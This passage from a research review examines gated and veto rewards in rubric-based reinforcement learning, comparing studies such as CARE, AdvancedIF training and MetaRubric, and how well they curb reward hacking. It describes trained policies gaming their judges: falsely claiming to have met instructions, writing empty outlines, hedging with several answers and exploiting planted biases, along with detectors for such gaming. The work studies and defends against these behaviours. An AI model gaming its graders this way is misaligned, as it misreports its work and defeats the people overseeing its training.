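The earlier arithmetic suggests switching a gate on once about 20% of rollouts pass it. A trainer who relies on the judge's pass rate may switch it on too soon, because judge errors can inflate a low pass rate. If the judge wrongly passes 5% of failures and wrongly fails 5% of successes, a policy that succeeds 1% of the time appears to pass about 6% of the time, and a measured pass rate of 20% corresponds to a true rate of about 17%.

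## Do models trained with gates game their rubrics less?

Models trained with gates probably game their rubrics somewhat less, but few experiments test the gate by itself. A controlled test would train two copies of a model with the same prompts, criteria and judge, using a gate for one and an average for the other, and then count how often each copy's answers game the rubric. Most teams that use gates have compared a whole new method with an older one, so it is unclear how much of any improvement came from the gate.

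The most direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues (September 2026), who trained the same small model twice. In both runs, a judge wrote prohibitions against tricks it had noticed. An answer that broke a prohibition scored zero in the first run but only had its average lowered in the second. The model trained with the zero-score gate did better on every benchmark they used. However, they didn't count how often the models used tricks, and the prohibitions kept changing during training.

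### How CARE finds a trick

The CARE method requires a reference answer for every prompt. The team took 10,000 requests from real conversations with chatbots, each with its own rubric, and had GPT-4.1 write an answer to each while able to see the rubric. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 then checked these answers for unmet criteria, false statements and unsafe content. Both models accepted 93.8% of the answers, and the team drew its final 9,000 from those. Human reviewers later checked 200 of the 9,000 and accepted 199.

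During training, the policy produces 16 rollouts per prompt. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, compares the highest-scoring rollout with the reference answer. It checks only the criteria the rollout met, since an answer can't have gamed a criterion it failed. It classifies each one as met in substance, as the reference meets it, or met through a loophole. Li and colleagues instruct it to ignore differences in length and style, and not to treat an answer as gaming merely because it is worse.

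In one case, the prompt asked for a sports broadcast script, but the criterion required only "a script", and the policy returned Python code. The judge could detect the problem because the reference was a broadcast script, so it added a Resist criterion that requires a broadcast script and rules out a programming one. In another case, the policy answered an Arabic prompt in a mixture of Arabic, Chinese characters and symbols, and the judge added a requirement to use only Arabic.

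The script criterion also works as a hurdle, because an empty answer would fail it. Li and colleagues sort the Resist criteria into 24 kinds, many of which cover failures that a model could produce without pressure from a rubric. Praising one's own answer is clearly aimed at the judge, but stopping after a code skeleton or returning plain text when the user asked for JSON may just be a mistake. A veto on such mistakes could raise scores on instruction-following tests even if it had no effect on gaming.

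The judge examines the top rollout because training reinforces it most. Li and colleagues support this choice with the idealised update described earlier, in which an answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Let *r*\* be an answer's true quality and Δ<sub>*t*</sub> the rubric's error at step *t*. After *T* updates, the odds of a better answer *y*<sup>+</sup> against a worse one *y*<sup>−</sup> are given by

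$$\log\frac{\pi_T(y^+)}{\pi_T(y^-)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^-)} + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t\,[r^*(y^+) - r^*(y^-)] + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t\,[\Delta_t(y^+) - \Delta_t(y^-)]$$

The first sum is the accumulated difference in quality, and the second is the accumulated difference in error. If the rubric keeps overrating the worse answer by more than the true difference, the model eventually becomes more likely to give the worse answer than the better one.

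The same formula shows why the choice between a veto and an average could matter. Suppose a good answer earns 0.80 and a gaming answer 0.85, with *η* = 1. After 100 updates, the odds of the gaming answer over the good one have grown by a factor of about 148. The judge then detects the trick. Restoring the original odds takes another 100 updates if an averaged criterion lowers the gaming answer's score to 0.75, but only seven if a veto lowers it to zero.

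CARE has few chances to make such repairs on any one prompt. Each step uses 96 prompts and a pass through the data takes about 94 steps, so each prompt appears only about three times in 300 steps. A new criterion takes effect the next time its prompt appears, so a prohibition written the first time applies to only about two more groups of rollouts. Most of its effect has to come from what the policy carries over to other prompts. With so few repeats, a veto helps because it immediately turns the gaming answer from the best in its group into the worst, which a small deduction might not do.

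In the audit mentioned earlier, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 both agreed with 95.2% of the judge's decisions about gaming when the judge had the reference answer, but with only 65.3% when it didn't. Human reviewers looked at 200 cases and agreed with 99.1% of the decisions made with the reference answer and 67.1% of those made without it.

The reference answer clearly helps, although the two auditing models had already approved the references. The audit covers how well the judge detected tricks and wrote prohibitions, but not how accurately it then applied those prohibitions to new rollouts. That accuracy determines how often a trick gets past the veto.

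### The same kind of criteria, vetoed or averaged

For the comparison, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a model with 7 billion parameters and no prior instruction training. CARE normally has a second part. When the judge finds no trick, it looks for the largest difference in quality between the top rollout and the reference, and turns that difference into a sharper ordinary criterion. The team switched this part off to study the prohibitions alone.

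The evaluation used three benchmarks. Arena-Hard-2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline model's answer on difficult requests. InfoBench splits each instruction into yes-or-no questions. FollowBench tests instructions with several constraints, and its "hard satisfaction rate" is the share of answers that meet every constraint.

| Training | Arena-Hard-2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench, all constraints met |
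|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 74.8 | 38.8 |
| Original rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Original rubric plus two generic anti-hacking criteria | 2.4 | 82.0 | 64.9 |
| Resist criteria, averaged | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| Resist criteria, veto | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Resist criteria, no reference answer | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |
| Sharper ordinary criteria only | 9.3 | 81.1 | 65.2 |
| Full CARE | 10.7 | 83.9 | 68.5 |

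The veto beat averaging by 1.9 points on Arena-Hard, 2.1 on InfoBench and 1.0 on FollowBench. It also led on the other five published scores, which include subsets and alternative measures of the same three benchmarks. On one of these, a version of Arena-Hard that adjusts for style, the gap grows to 4.2 points (9.3 against 5.1), so longer or better-formatted answers are unlikely to explain the veto's advantage.

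Averaged Resist criteria did little on their own. Compared with the original rubric, they raised the Arena-Hard score by 1.4 points and the FollowBench score by 0.6, while the InfoBench score was slightly lower. Li and colleagues attribute the difference between the two runs to compensation. The results fit that explanation but don't confirm it, because the same pattern would appear if the veto taught the model to avoid ordinary mistakes faster.

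Writing the right prohibitions mattered at least as much as enforcing them strictly. Without the reference answer, the model trained with the Resist criteria scored 5.5 points lower on InfoBench and 5.1 lower on FollowBench, which put it below the model trained with the original rubric on both. Replacing the veto with an average lowered the scores by 2.1 and 1.0 points. The veto mattered more only on Arena-Hard. A designer who can't tell gaming from honest work may therefore do better with no anti-hacking criteria than with badly chosen ones.

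Some simpler alternatives also did well. Two generic criteria against gaming, averaged into every rubric and never updated, did slightly better on FollowBench than the tailored vetoes. Sharper ordinary criteria, with no prohibitions, raised the Arena-Hard score to 9.3.

The team ran each version of this comparison once. They repeated full CARE with three random seeds, and all three runs ended with a win rate of 45.0% against GPT-4.1's reference answers, compared with 47% in the main run. They calculated a confidence interval for full CARE's lead over the veto-only version, but not for the difference between the veto and the average. The gaps were one or two points, so a second pair of runs could have reduced the veto's lead or removed it on some benchmarks.

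The two runs also ended up with different criteria. Once the policies began to differ, the judge saw different top rollouts and wrote different prohibitions. The team deliberately changed only the scoring rule, so it is fair to attribute the difference in results to that rule. But part of the rule's effect may have come through the criteria that the judge wrote.

### Does the decline late in training stop?

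Gaming often appears late in training, after the policy has learned most of what it can from the rubric. Li and colleagues therefore tracked each policy's win rate against the reference answers over 300 steps, using 300 held-out prompts and Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. With the original rubric, the win rate peaked around step 100 and then gradually fell. The two generic criteria delayed the fall until about step 220.

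The judge-written prohibitions kept the win rate fairly stable to the end of the run with or without a veto, though it stayed higher with one. This suggests that tailored criteria prevented the late decline even when breaking them only lowered an average score, and that the veto mainly raised the win rate at which the policy settled. No run gave the two generic criteria a veto, so their fading benefit doesn't show that the benefit of a fixed veto would also fade.

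Full CARE was the only version whose win rate kept rising. That win rate was measured against answers that also guided the training, so Li and colleagues also tested full CARE against Qwen3-8B-Thinking, which played no part in training. Full CARE's win rate against that model rose from 16% to 69%. At step 300, full CARE led the version with prohibitions alone by 23 points on the original measure (95% confidence interval 15 to 29). That lead comes from adding sharper ordinary criteria to the vetoes, so the veto can't account for most of CARE's success on this measure. The method also made each training step 41% slower than ordinary rubric training.

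A falling win rate is only an indirect sign of gaming. *Rubric Dropout* describes a more direct measure, in which the training judge and a stronger judge grade the same answers at regular checkpoints. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's do not, the policy has probably learned to exploit the training judge. CARE's published curves don't allow this comparison because the training scores come from rubrics that keep getting stricter.

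A medical experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changed how the criteria were scored but kept their wording the same. Training on a weighted sum made the model's answers less appropriate than the untrained model's. Grouping the criteria so that they had to be met together recovered a third of that loss, so the scoring rule has some effect of its own.

### Training with every criterion as a gate

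Li and colleagues cite two earlier projects as evidence that veto-style rewards work. In one, He and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with their all-or-nothing reward. They compared this reward with the share of criteria met and with a half-and-half mixture of the two.

Their benchmark, AdvancedIF, has three categories: complex single-turn requests, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, and instructions in the system prompt, which a developer writes to govern the whole conversation. The table gives the percentage of answers that met all their criteria.

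| Training reward | Single-turn | Carried over | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| Share of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Half and half | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |

The all-or-nothing reward has the best average, 4.5 points above the fractional one. But the benchmark counts only answers that meet every criterion, which is also what the all-or-nothing reward trains for, so that policy would probably score higher even if neither policy gamed anything. He and colleagues give this match between reward and test as one explanation, and suggest that errors on individual criteria may also make the fractional reward noisier.

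The table also contains at least one error. The three category scores in the half-and-half row average 52.8, but the table gives 55.7. The single-turn score is also 55.7, so someone may have copied one number into the other's place. If the average is right, the single-turn score should be about 64.3. If the category scores are right, the mixture did worse than either of the rewards it combines.

The single-turn and carried-over scores in the fractional row may have been swapped. The single-turn score is 11 points below the untrained model's, while the carried-over score is 8 points above the all-or-nothing result. Every other model in the paper does better on single-turn requests than on carried-over instructions. Switching the two scores back would leave the average unchanged and put the all-or-nothing reward ahead in all three categories.

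Results in *Autorubric* make the swap more plausible. In its experiment, a smaller model trained with a fractional reward on AdvancedIF's single-turn prompts. The number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 on the 81 validation prompts, and answers became a third shorter. The same prompts were used to choose the best checkpoint, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated. Still, the result shows that a fractional reward can increase the share of answers that meet every criterion, instead of lowering it sharply.

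Tests that score answers differently would help distinguish better instruction following from a better match with the benchmark. After all-or-nothing training, Maverick's score on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, rose from 37.4 to 40.3. Its score on IFEval, where code checks whether answers follow the instructions, rose from 89.9 to 90.0, though it had little room to improve. He et al. report no scores on these tests for the other two rewards.

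The policy still gamed the judge when every criterion was a gate, so the team added the two criteria against self-praise and unfinished answers. Self-praise can raise a score more under an all-or-nothing rule than under an average. If it persuades the judge that the only missed criterion has been met, the score rises from 0 to 1 rather than by that criterion's share.

He et al. write that the extra criteria "fully address this issue", but their published evidence is a pair of answers to the same prompt, in which a teacher asks for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. The model trained with the extra criteria writes five jokes and stops. Without them, the model follows most of the jokes with a note on which requirements they meet, then says it has followed the instructions, revises one joke and prints the whole set again several times.

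The difference is striking, but one prompt can't show how common the behaviour was. The comparison also doesn't test the gate, because removing the criteria removes the model's only explicit instruction-level penalty for self-praise. A better test would be to count self-assessments in answers from the all-or-nothing and fractional runs, if both included the two criteria. This would show whether a strict penalty suppresses self-assessments better than a deduction. He and colleagues report only the benchmark scores for those runs.

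A second pair of answers suggests that the judge's accuracy mattered too. The team compared its own trained judge with an ordinary Maverick model. The trained judge agreed more closely with human graders, with an F1 of 0.728 against 0.515. (F1 combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives it finds.) When asked for a child's party invitation with only five exclamation points, the policy trained with the weaker judge used too many, then added a false count and rewrote the invitation over and over. The policy trained with the better judge also broke the limit, but it finished the invitation without arguing that it had complied.

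### Gains from whole systems

The other project Li and colleagues cite, *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), combined a veto with a rubric for detecting reward hacking. In an explainer with the same title, Bessi (2025) reports that the team used more than 10,000 rubrics but only 5,000 training examples. The resulting model, Rubicon-preview, gained 5.2 points on humanities-focused benchmarks. It also beat DeepSeek-V3, a model more than 20 times its size, by 2.4 points.

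These gains are impressive for so little training data, but they come from comparing the finished model with its starting point and with a different model, which can't show how much the veto contributed. The results look less consistent in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), where Rubicon-preview did better than its starting model on several open-ended benchmarks, especially Arena-Hard-2.0, but worse on two tests of instruction following, IFEval and IFBench. That comparison doesn't isolate the veto either, so it can't show whether the veto contributed to the gains or the declines.

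Tian and colleagues come a little closer to a controlled comparison. They trained a model to answer questions about images, using 50,248 examples with about seven criteria each. One run rewarded only the final answer. Two others added the rubric, including the veto on named errors such as hallucinated chart values. One of these two gave each answer a single combined score, and the other applied the credit for each criterion to the part of the answer that supported the judge's verdict.

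The starting model averaged 64.93 across four general and academic test scores. The answer-only run reached 66.25, the run with the combined score 67.74, and the run with the more precise version 68.04. The two rubric runs therefore finished about 1.5 to 1.8 points above the answer-only run, but both added partial credit and the veto together. The answer-only run also used 480 prompts per batch, compared with 192 for the main rubric run. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gain.

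The benchmarks are also poorly suited to testing whether the veto makes hallucinations rarer, which is its purpose. Tian and colleagues discuss hallucination tests such as HallusionBench and POPE, but their results come from general, academic, mathematical and chart benchmarks. They show two examples in which rubric training corrected a visual or reasoning error, but they don't measure how often such errors occurred. On the chart benchmark's reasoning questions, where invented values should affect the score, the answer-only model scored slightly higher than the rubric-trained model, at 57.0 against 56.6.

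Yu and colleagues have the broadest set of results. They trained a model on three separate collections of image questions and tested it on 15 benchmarks. For each collection, they compared their rubric reward with an ordinary reward for a verifiable answer.

| Training data | Answer reward | Rubric reward with gate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 | 1.3 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 | 1.7 |
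| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 | 0.8 |

The average score improved with all three collections, although scores on individual benchmarks sometimes fell. With DeepVision, for example, the rubric reward raised the MathVerse score from 73.9 to 79.6 but lowered the DynaMath score from 80.0 to 76.4.

Yu and colleagues' method combines several changes. It adds rubrics, checks many criteria with code, hides the correct answers from the model that extracts values, rescales scores within each group, trains the judge and applies the mask for essential criteria. The controlled tests in the main text vary the judge's training and the information it receives, but none removes the mask from policy training. The appendices on rubric formats and prompts don't include such a test either.

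Their choice of checkpoints could also hide gaming. They saved the policy every 100 steps for 1,000 steps and reported the checkpoint with the best average on the 15 benchmarks. If a policy improved for 400 steps and then began to exploit its rubric, the reported score would come from before the decline. The full training curves are more informative. On many benchmarks, the policy trained with the answer reward levelled off or got worse, while the one trained with the rubric reward usually held steady or kept improving. But the answer-reward policy had no rubric to game, so comparing the curves can't show whether the gate kept the rubric-reward policy from gaming its rubric.

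## How do gates fail when a model is optimised against them?

A gate can fail in two ways once a model trains against it. The judge may pass answers that don't meet the gated criterion, which Mahmoud and colleagues call verifier failure. Or the judge may apply the criterion correctly while the answers get worse in a way no criterion covers, which they call a rubric-design limitation. They measured the two separately. A better judge helps only with verifier failure. None of their runs used a gate, so applying their results to gates is an inference.

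### A judge that is too generous

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. The reward was an ordinary weighted sum. They did each run twice, changing only the judge from GPT-4o-mini to the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers against the same rubrics but did not influence training.

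Their main measure tracks what the policy has just learned. Every 25 steps, they list the criteria that the training judge credits now but didn't credit at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_j w_j N_j J_j}{\sum_j w_j N_j}$$

*N<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the training judge newly credits criterion *j*, and *J<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if all three panel members reject that credit. A credit isn't counted if even one panel member accepts it, so the measure is probably too low.

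| Training judge | Domain | Wrong credits before training (share of all verdicts) | New credits that the panel rejects during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini looks like a tolerable judge in the third column. The untrained medical model met criteria worth roughly 30% of the rubric's weight, so the judge was passing about 15% of the unmet criteria, far below the 63% at which gaming broke even in the earlier example. The exploitation rate is instead the share of new passes that are false, and it can rise simply because the policy runs out of legitimate ways to improve. If a hurdle behaved like the other criteria, about two-thirds of the hurdle passes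 that the medical policy gained late in training would be false. Each false hurdle pass would also unlock the rest of the score, whereas a false pass on an ordinary criterion adds only that criterion's share.

A fixed test would have given little warning. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 (medical) and 74.5 (science) against human experts' verdicts on another set of answers, using a version of F1 that weights passes and fails equally. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 on both, only four to six points higher, yet the two graders differed sevenfold in wrong credits during training. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on the same test, no better than GPT-OSS-120B, so the panel is a useful second opinion but can also be wrong.

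Results on HealthBench, which was not used in training, are consistent with the panel's. The medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although its training reward was still rising. The policy trained with the strong judge kept its gains to the end. Exploitation also rose by about 25 points in larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, when they were trained with the weak judge. Each setting was run only once.

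Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36%, the answer supplied only some of the things the criterion required. In another 35%, the judge treated something as stated when it wasn't. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim. These shares hardly changed across judges, domains or stages of training.

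The largest group suggests a practical change to how hurdles are written. Given the hurdle "Recommends a flight that lands before noon and leaves on the user's date", a judge may check the time and forget the date. Splitting it into two hurdles would make each one simpler to check, but would also produce more false fails.

### Letting code check the answer

Yu and colleagues tested their trained judge on 1,000 deliberately bad answers, 250 in each of four classes. An answer in the "no final answer" class may mention the right value in its working but never gives it as the final answer. The adversarial answers came from probing the judge for weaknesses. The table gives the false-pass rate for single criteria.

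| Class of bad answer | Full method | Without code checks | Judge sees the image | Extractor sees the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% | 14.1% | 15.7% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% | 6.6% | 7.5% |
| Adversarial | 18.0% | 21.2% | 18.7% | 22.4% |

On ordinary answers, all four versions graded between 94.6% and 95.3% of criteria correctly, and the version without code checks was nominally the best. The differences appear only on the kinds of answers a policy might drift towards. They are modest, and with 250 answers per class, a three-point gap could partly be chance.

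Code checks help less than one might expect because a language model still has to find the value that the code compares. On the adversarial answers, criteria with a code check had a false-pass rate of 21.4%, against 13.7% for those that the judge decided alone. The two groups contain different criteria, so the comparison doesn't show that code makes grading worse, but it does point to extraction as the weak step. Suppose an answer to the Lisbon request discusses an 11 a.m. flight at length and then recommends the 3 p.m. one. If the extractor returns "11 a.m.", the code will pass the answer even though the recommended flight leaves after noon.

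If a hurdle consisted of one such criterion, 18% would be low enough to deter gaming in the main example, where the limit was 63%. It would be too high on a hard prompt that the policy can honestly solve only one time in five, because the limit there was about 13%.

### Answers that only claim to answer

He and colleagues found that policies told the judge they had followed every instruction, but didn't report how often this happened. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate. It compares two ways of preparing a model before rubric training, both using a larger "teacher" model that can see the rubric. In ordinary fine-tuning, the student learns to copy the teacher's complete answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. Both students then trained against the rubric with the same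 judge, Qwen3-32B.

After 600 training steps on science questions, a keyword search flagged claims of correctness or compliance in 75.2% of the fine-tuned policy's answers and 1.7% of the distilled policy's. One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The fine-tuned policy's answer stated that it had presented the derivation and met the criteria, but it derived nothing, and the judge gave it full marks. The distilled policy's answer included formulas and scored 0.648.

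As a remedy, the same judge graded the flagged answers again, with new instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that supported each credit. The fine-tuned policy's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the distilled policy's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. A script also checked that the quotations were real and had some content, but it accounted for only about 0.02 of the drop. Most of the correction therefore came from the new instructions, though the experiment can't separate the effect of the warning about such claims from that of requiring quotations.

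Quoted evidence suits a hurdle because supporting a single criterion takes little work. In the Lisbon flight example, the judge would have to copy out the sentence that recommends a flight and gives its arrival time. But Wang, Shi and colleagues used quotation only to regrade finished answers. A policy trained against a judge that quotes evidence might learn to write sentences that are easy to quote but empty.

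The regrading was also limited to answers that the keyword search had flagged, so a policy that gamed the judge with different wording would have kept its score. In a separate comparison, a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, applied the stricter instructions to every answer. The distilled policies still led on science questions, by 0.735 to 0.682 for the smaller model and 0.829 to 0.815 for the larger one. Mahmoud and colleagues' policies learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini, but here it played no part in training.

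The cause of the fine-tuned policy's failure is less certain. Its teacher was told to maximise the rubric score, so the teacher's answers may have contained the claims that training later amplified. A second run tested this by asking the teacher only for a complete answer. In that run, the policy learned to exploit the rubric another way, by writing outlines that listed what to explain without explaining it. By step 896, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of its answers as possible outlines, and regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. A veto on self-praise would have missed every outline that didn't also contain self-praise. A hurdle that required quoted content could have caught both exploits.

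A gate can't separate good rollouts from bad ones if the judge gives them all full marks. At step 600 of the first run, all eight rollouts received full rubric credit in 41.2% of the fine-tuned policy's groups. Rubric scores within each of those groups were therefore identical, and a hurdle graded by the same lenient judge would have passed every rollout.

### Credit without content

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses the term "Vacuous Credit" for points that a judge gives when the required information or action is missing altogether. In its example, a patient with a stent asks how often to go for checkups and whether the schedule varies by region. A criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives it the point.

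One experiment tested whether judges give credit for generic statements when the required content is missing. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 rollouts that had earned credit on some criterion, deleting everything that satisfied it and leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had credited the intact answer, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When the edit instead removed the generic statements and kept the required content, the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of their credits. Removing the required content therefore lost more credits, but it usually didn't change the verdict.

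These rates are far above those in Yu and colleagues' audit, probably because each edited answer is still on topic. They are also above the 63% limit from the earlier example. If a hurdle had the same weakness, a policy could gain by discussing the user's goal without meeting it, even though a failed hurdle scores zero. The edited answers aren't a policy's own output, but the outlines in Wang, Shi and colleagues' experiment suggest that policies do end up producing similar answers.

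Fan and Yoon respond by having the judge give each criterion three scores between 0 and 1. One is for satisfaction, one for coverage (whether the answer contains the required content) and one for support (whether evidence backs it up). The criterion earns the lowest of the three:

$$\rho_k = \min\left(u_k^{\text{sat}},\, u_k^{\text{cov}},\, u_k^{\text{sup}}\right)$$

With yes-or-no scores, this would put a small gate inside every criterion, since all three checks would have to pass, and it would have a gate's drawbacks. Suppose each check passes an empty answer 82% of the time and wrongly fails a good one 5% of the time, independently of the others. An empty answer then passes all three 55% of the time and a good one 86% of the time. With the earlier scores of 0.9 for gaming and 0.6 for honest work, gaming would average 0.50 and honest work 0.51, so the three checks would only just deter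 gaming. In practice the errors wouldn't be independent, since one judge gives all three scores.

When Fan and Yoon removed the evidence checks, the policy's score fell by 1.2 points on HealthBench-Hard and 2.6 on a test of dental X-ray questions. Freezing the rubric's wording and weights, which their method normally revises during training, lowered the scores more, by 3.2 and 4.4 points. They ran each configuration only once and measured benchmark scores, not false credit.

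### How soon a policy finds a weakness

A real judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to say which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by planting one bias at a time. They add a bonus to an ordinary rubric score whenever a second judge finds a chosen feature:

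$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

The variable *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and *α* is 0.5 in the main runs. The eight settings that Gupta and Joshi's survey mentions come from testing four features on two datasets. The policy, a small Qwen model, exploited the feature in six of them. The team dates the start of hacking to the step at which two signals have both passed a threshold: the gap between the biased and unbiased scores, and the share of high-scoring answers that contain the feature.

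| Dataset | Feature that earns the bonus | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Output format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in the successful ones. Within each dataset, the policy discovered features in the order of their odds ratios. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that a feature found in good answers spreads along with them, whereas one found in bad answers has to overcome their low scores. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits Egashira and colleagues' finding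 that phrases associated with bad answers tended to disappear.

Self-praise was the slowest trick to appear on both datasets, and it is also the one designers most often forbid. A veto against it would almost never have triggered in the first 400 steps, and by then a policy might have found a trick that looks more like good work. But the order in which tricks appear depends on the policy's starting point. In Wang, Shi and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning may already have taught the policy to praise its own work.

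Fooling a gate increases the reward more than this bonus does, but the planted biases give some reason to think that the size of the increase matters less than one might fear. For the format bias, the share of answers with the feature took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% whether *α* was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. The policy's ability to produce the feature seems to have mattered more. When the team asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

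Some of the policies ended up worse than the model they started from. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the untrained model scored 31.7, the policy without a planted bias 33.3 and the self-praising one 23.7. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising policy trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5, against 8.5 for its unbiased counterpart. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the model judging Arena-Hard also rewards some of the same features. This weakens one part of the case for CARE's vetoes, whose clearest advantage over averaging was on a version of Arena-Hard.

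### Noticing in time

The training reward is a poor indicator of reward hacking because it keeps rising while a policy exploits its judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, sample ten answers per prompt, and measure how much less likely those answers become under the policy when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. The signal tracked the panel's scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, and the checkpoint it identified as best was within 100 steps of the panel's choice. Under the weak judge, this meant stopping around the middle of training, which limits the damage but doesn't fix the judge.

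Wang, Hao and colleagues built a detection agent that reads the training log and compares early answers with late ones. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and overall scores, but not the planted bonus. Its best version found the start of hacking in all six runs, with errors totalling 120 steps, 82 of them in the format run. Two simpler monitors that looked at one step at a time missed three of the six. All six runs contained hacking, so the results give no false-alarm rate.

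### Several answers at once

If a hurdle checks only whether an answer contains the right value, a model can improve its chance of passing by giving several. In July 2026, Mercor noticed models doing this on APEX-Agents, its benchmark of work in banking, consulting and corporate law. Bennett and colleagues call it "scattergunning". For example, when a valuation could use either the mean or the median, a model can present both so that the right one is included, but a client would still have to choose between them.

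Version 1.1 introduced three measures against hedging, in which a model offers alternative answers instead of committing to one. Domain experts revised the tasks so that each had one correct answer that a model could find in the files. The instructions warned models not to hedge. A new judge gave zero for any rubric item on which the answer offered alternatives, though not for the whole answer. Despite the warning, some older models lost more than 20% of their single-attempt score under the new judge, while most of the newest models lost nothing.

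The stricter judge also wrongly failed honest answers more often. Its false-negative rate on 354 hand-labelled items was 8.0%, up from 5.3% for the previous grader, because a helpful note in brackets can look much like a hedge. That rate is acceptable for single items, but the errors would add up if several of the items were hurdles. Zeroing only the affected item, rather than the whole answer, limits the effect of these errors.

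The AI Consumer Index similarly requires every recommended product to qualify. Both rules come from benchmarks of finished models, so no policy has been trained against either. Such training might teach a policy to present its second answer as a footnote.

### Faults that no criterion names

Even if every verdict is correct, the score depends only on the verdicts, *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c<sub>n</sub>*, whether the formula adds them, multiplies them or gates on some of them. Two answers with the same verdicts therefore get the same score, even if one is concise and accurate and the other contains three pages of doubtful advice. A gate changes how much each verdict counts, but the score still can't reflect a difference that no verdict records. If the doubtful advice also happens to meet a few more criteria, training will favour the answer that contains it.

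Something like this happened in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge. Judging without the rubric, the panel rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher than the untrained model on completeness, on a seven-point scale, but lower on factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (1.10) and conciseness (2.91). Answers had become 2.8 times as long. Using the strong judge instead of the weak one reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 but didn't prevent it.

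The rubric-free judges were instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to mark down an answer that "lists many items but gets several wrong". This is sensible for medicine, but it biases the comparison against the long answers that rubric training produces, so the size of the decline depends partly on the prompt.

The most likely cause is that the rubrics mainly reward answers for what they contain. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of presence criteria that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The imbalance is smaller in HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, at 76.1% to 22.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that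 this evidence is correlational, because they didn't retrain with a rebalanced rubric.

Hurdles are presence criteria too, so adding one to such a rubric wouldn't correct the imbalance. A designer could instead gate on the missing quality, for example by requiring that the answer contain no false claims. But a long medical answer might make 40 claims, and if each were true 98% of the time, only 45% of answers would pass even with a perfect judge. The gate would favour short answers, which may be welcome, but it would also give zero to a good answer with one minor error. It would cover what the rubric missed, but a real judge would have to verify all 40 claims, and its mistakes would again affect the grade.

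### Adding criteria during training

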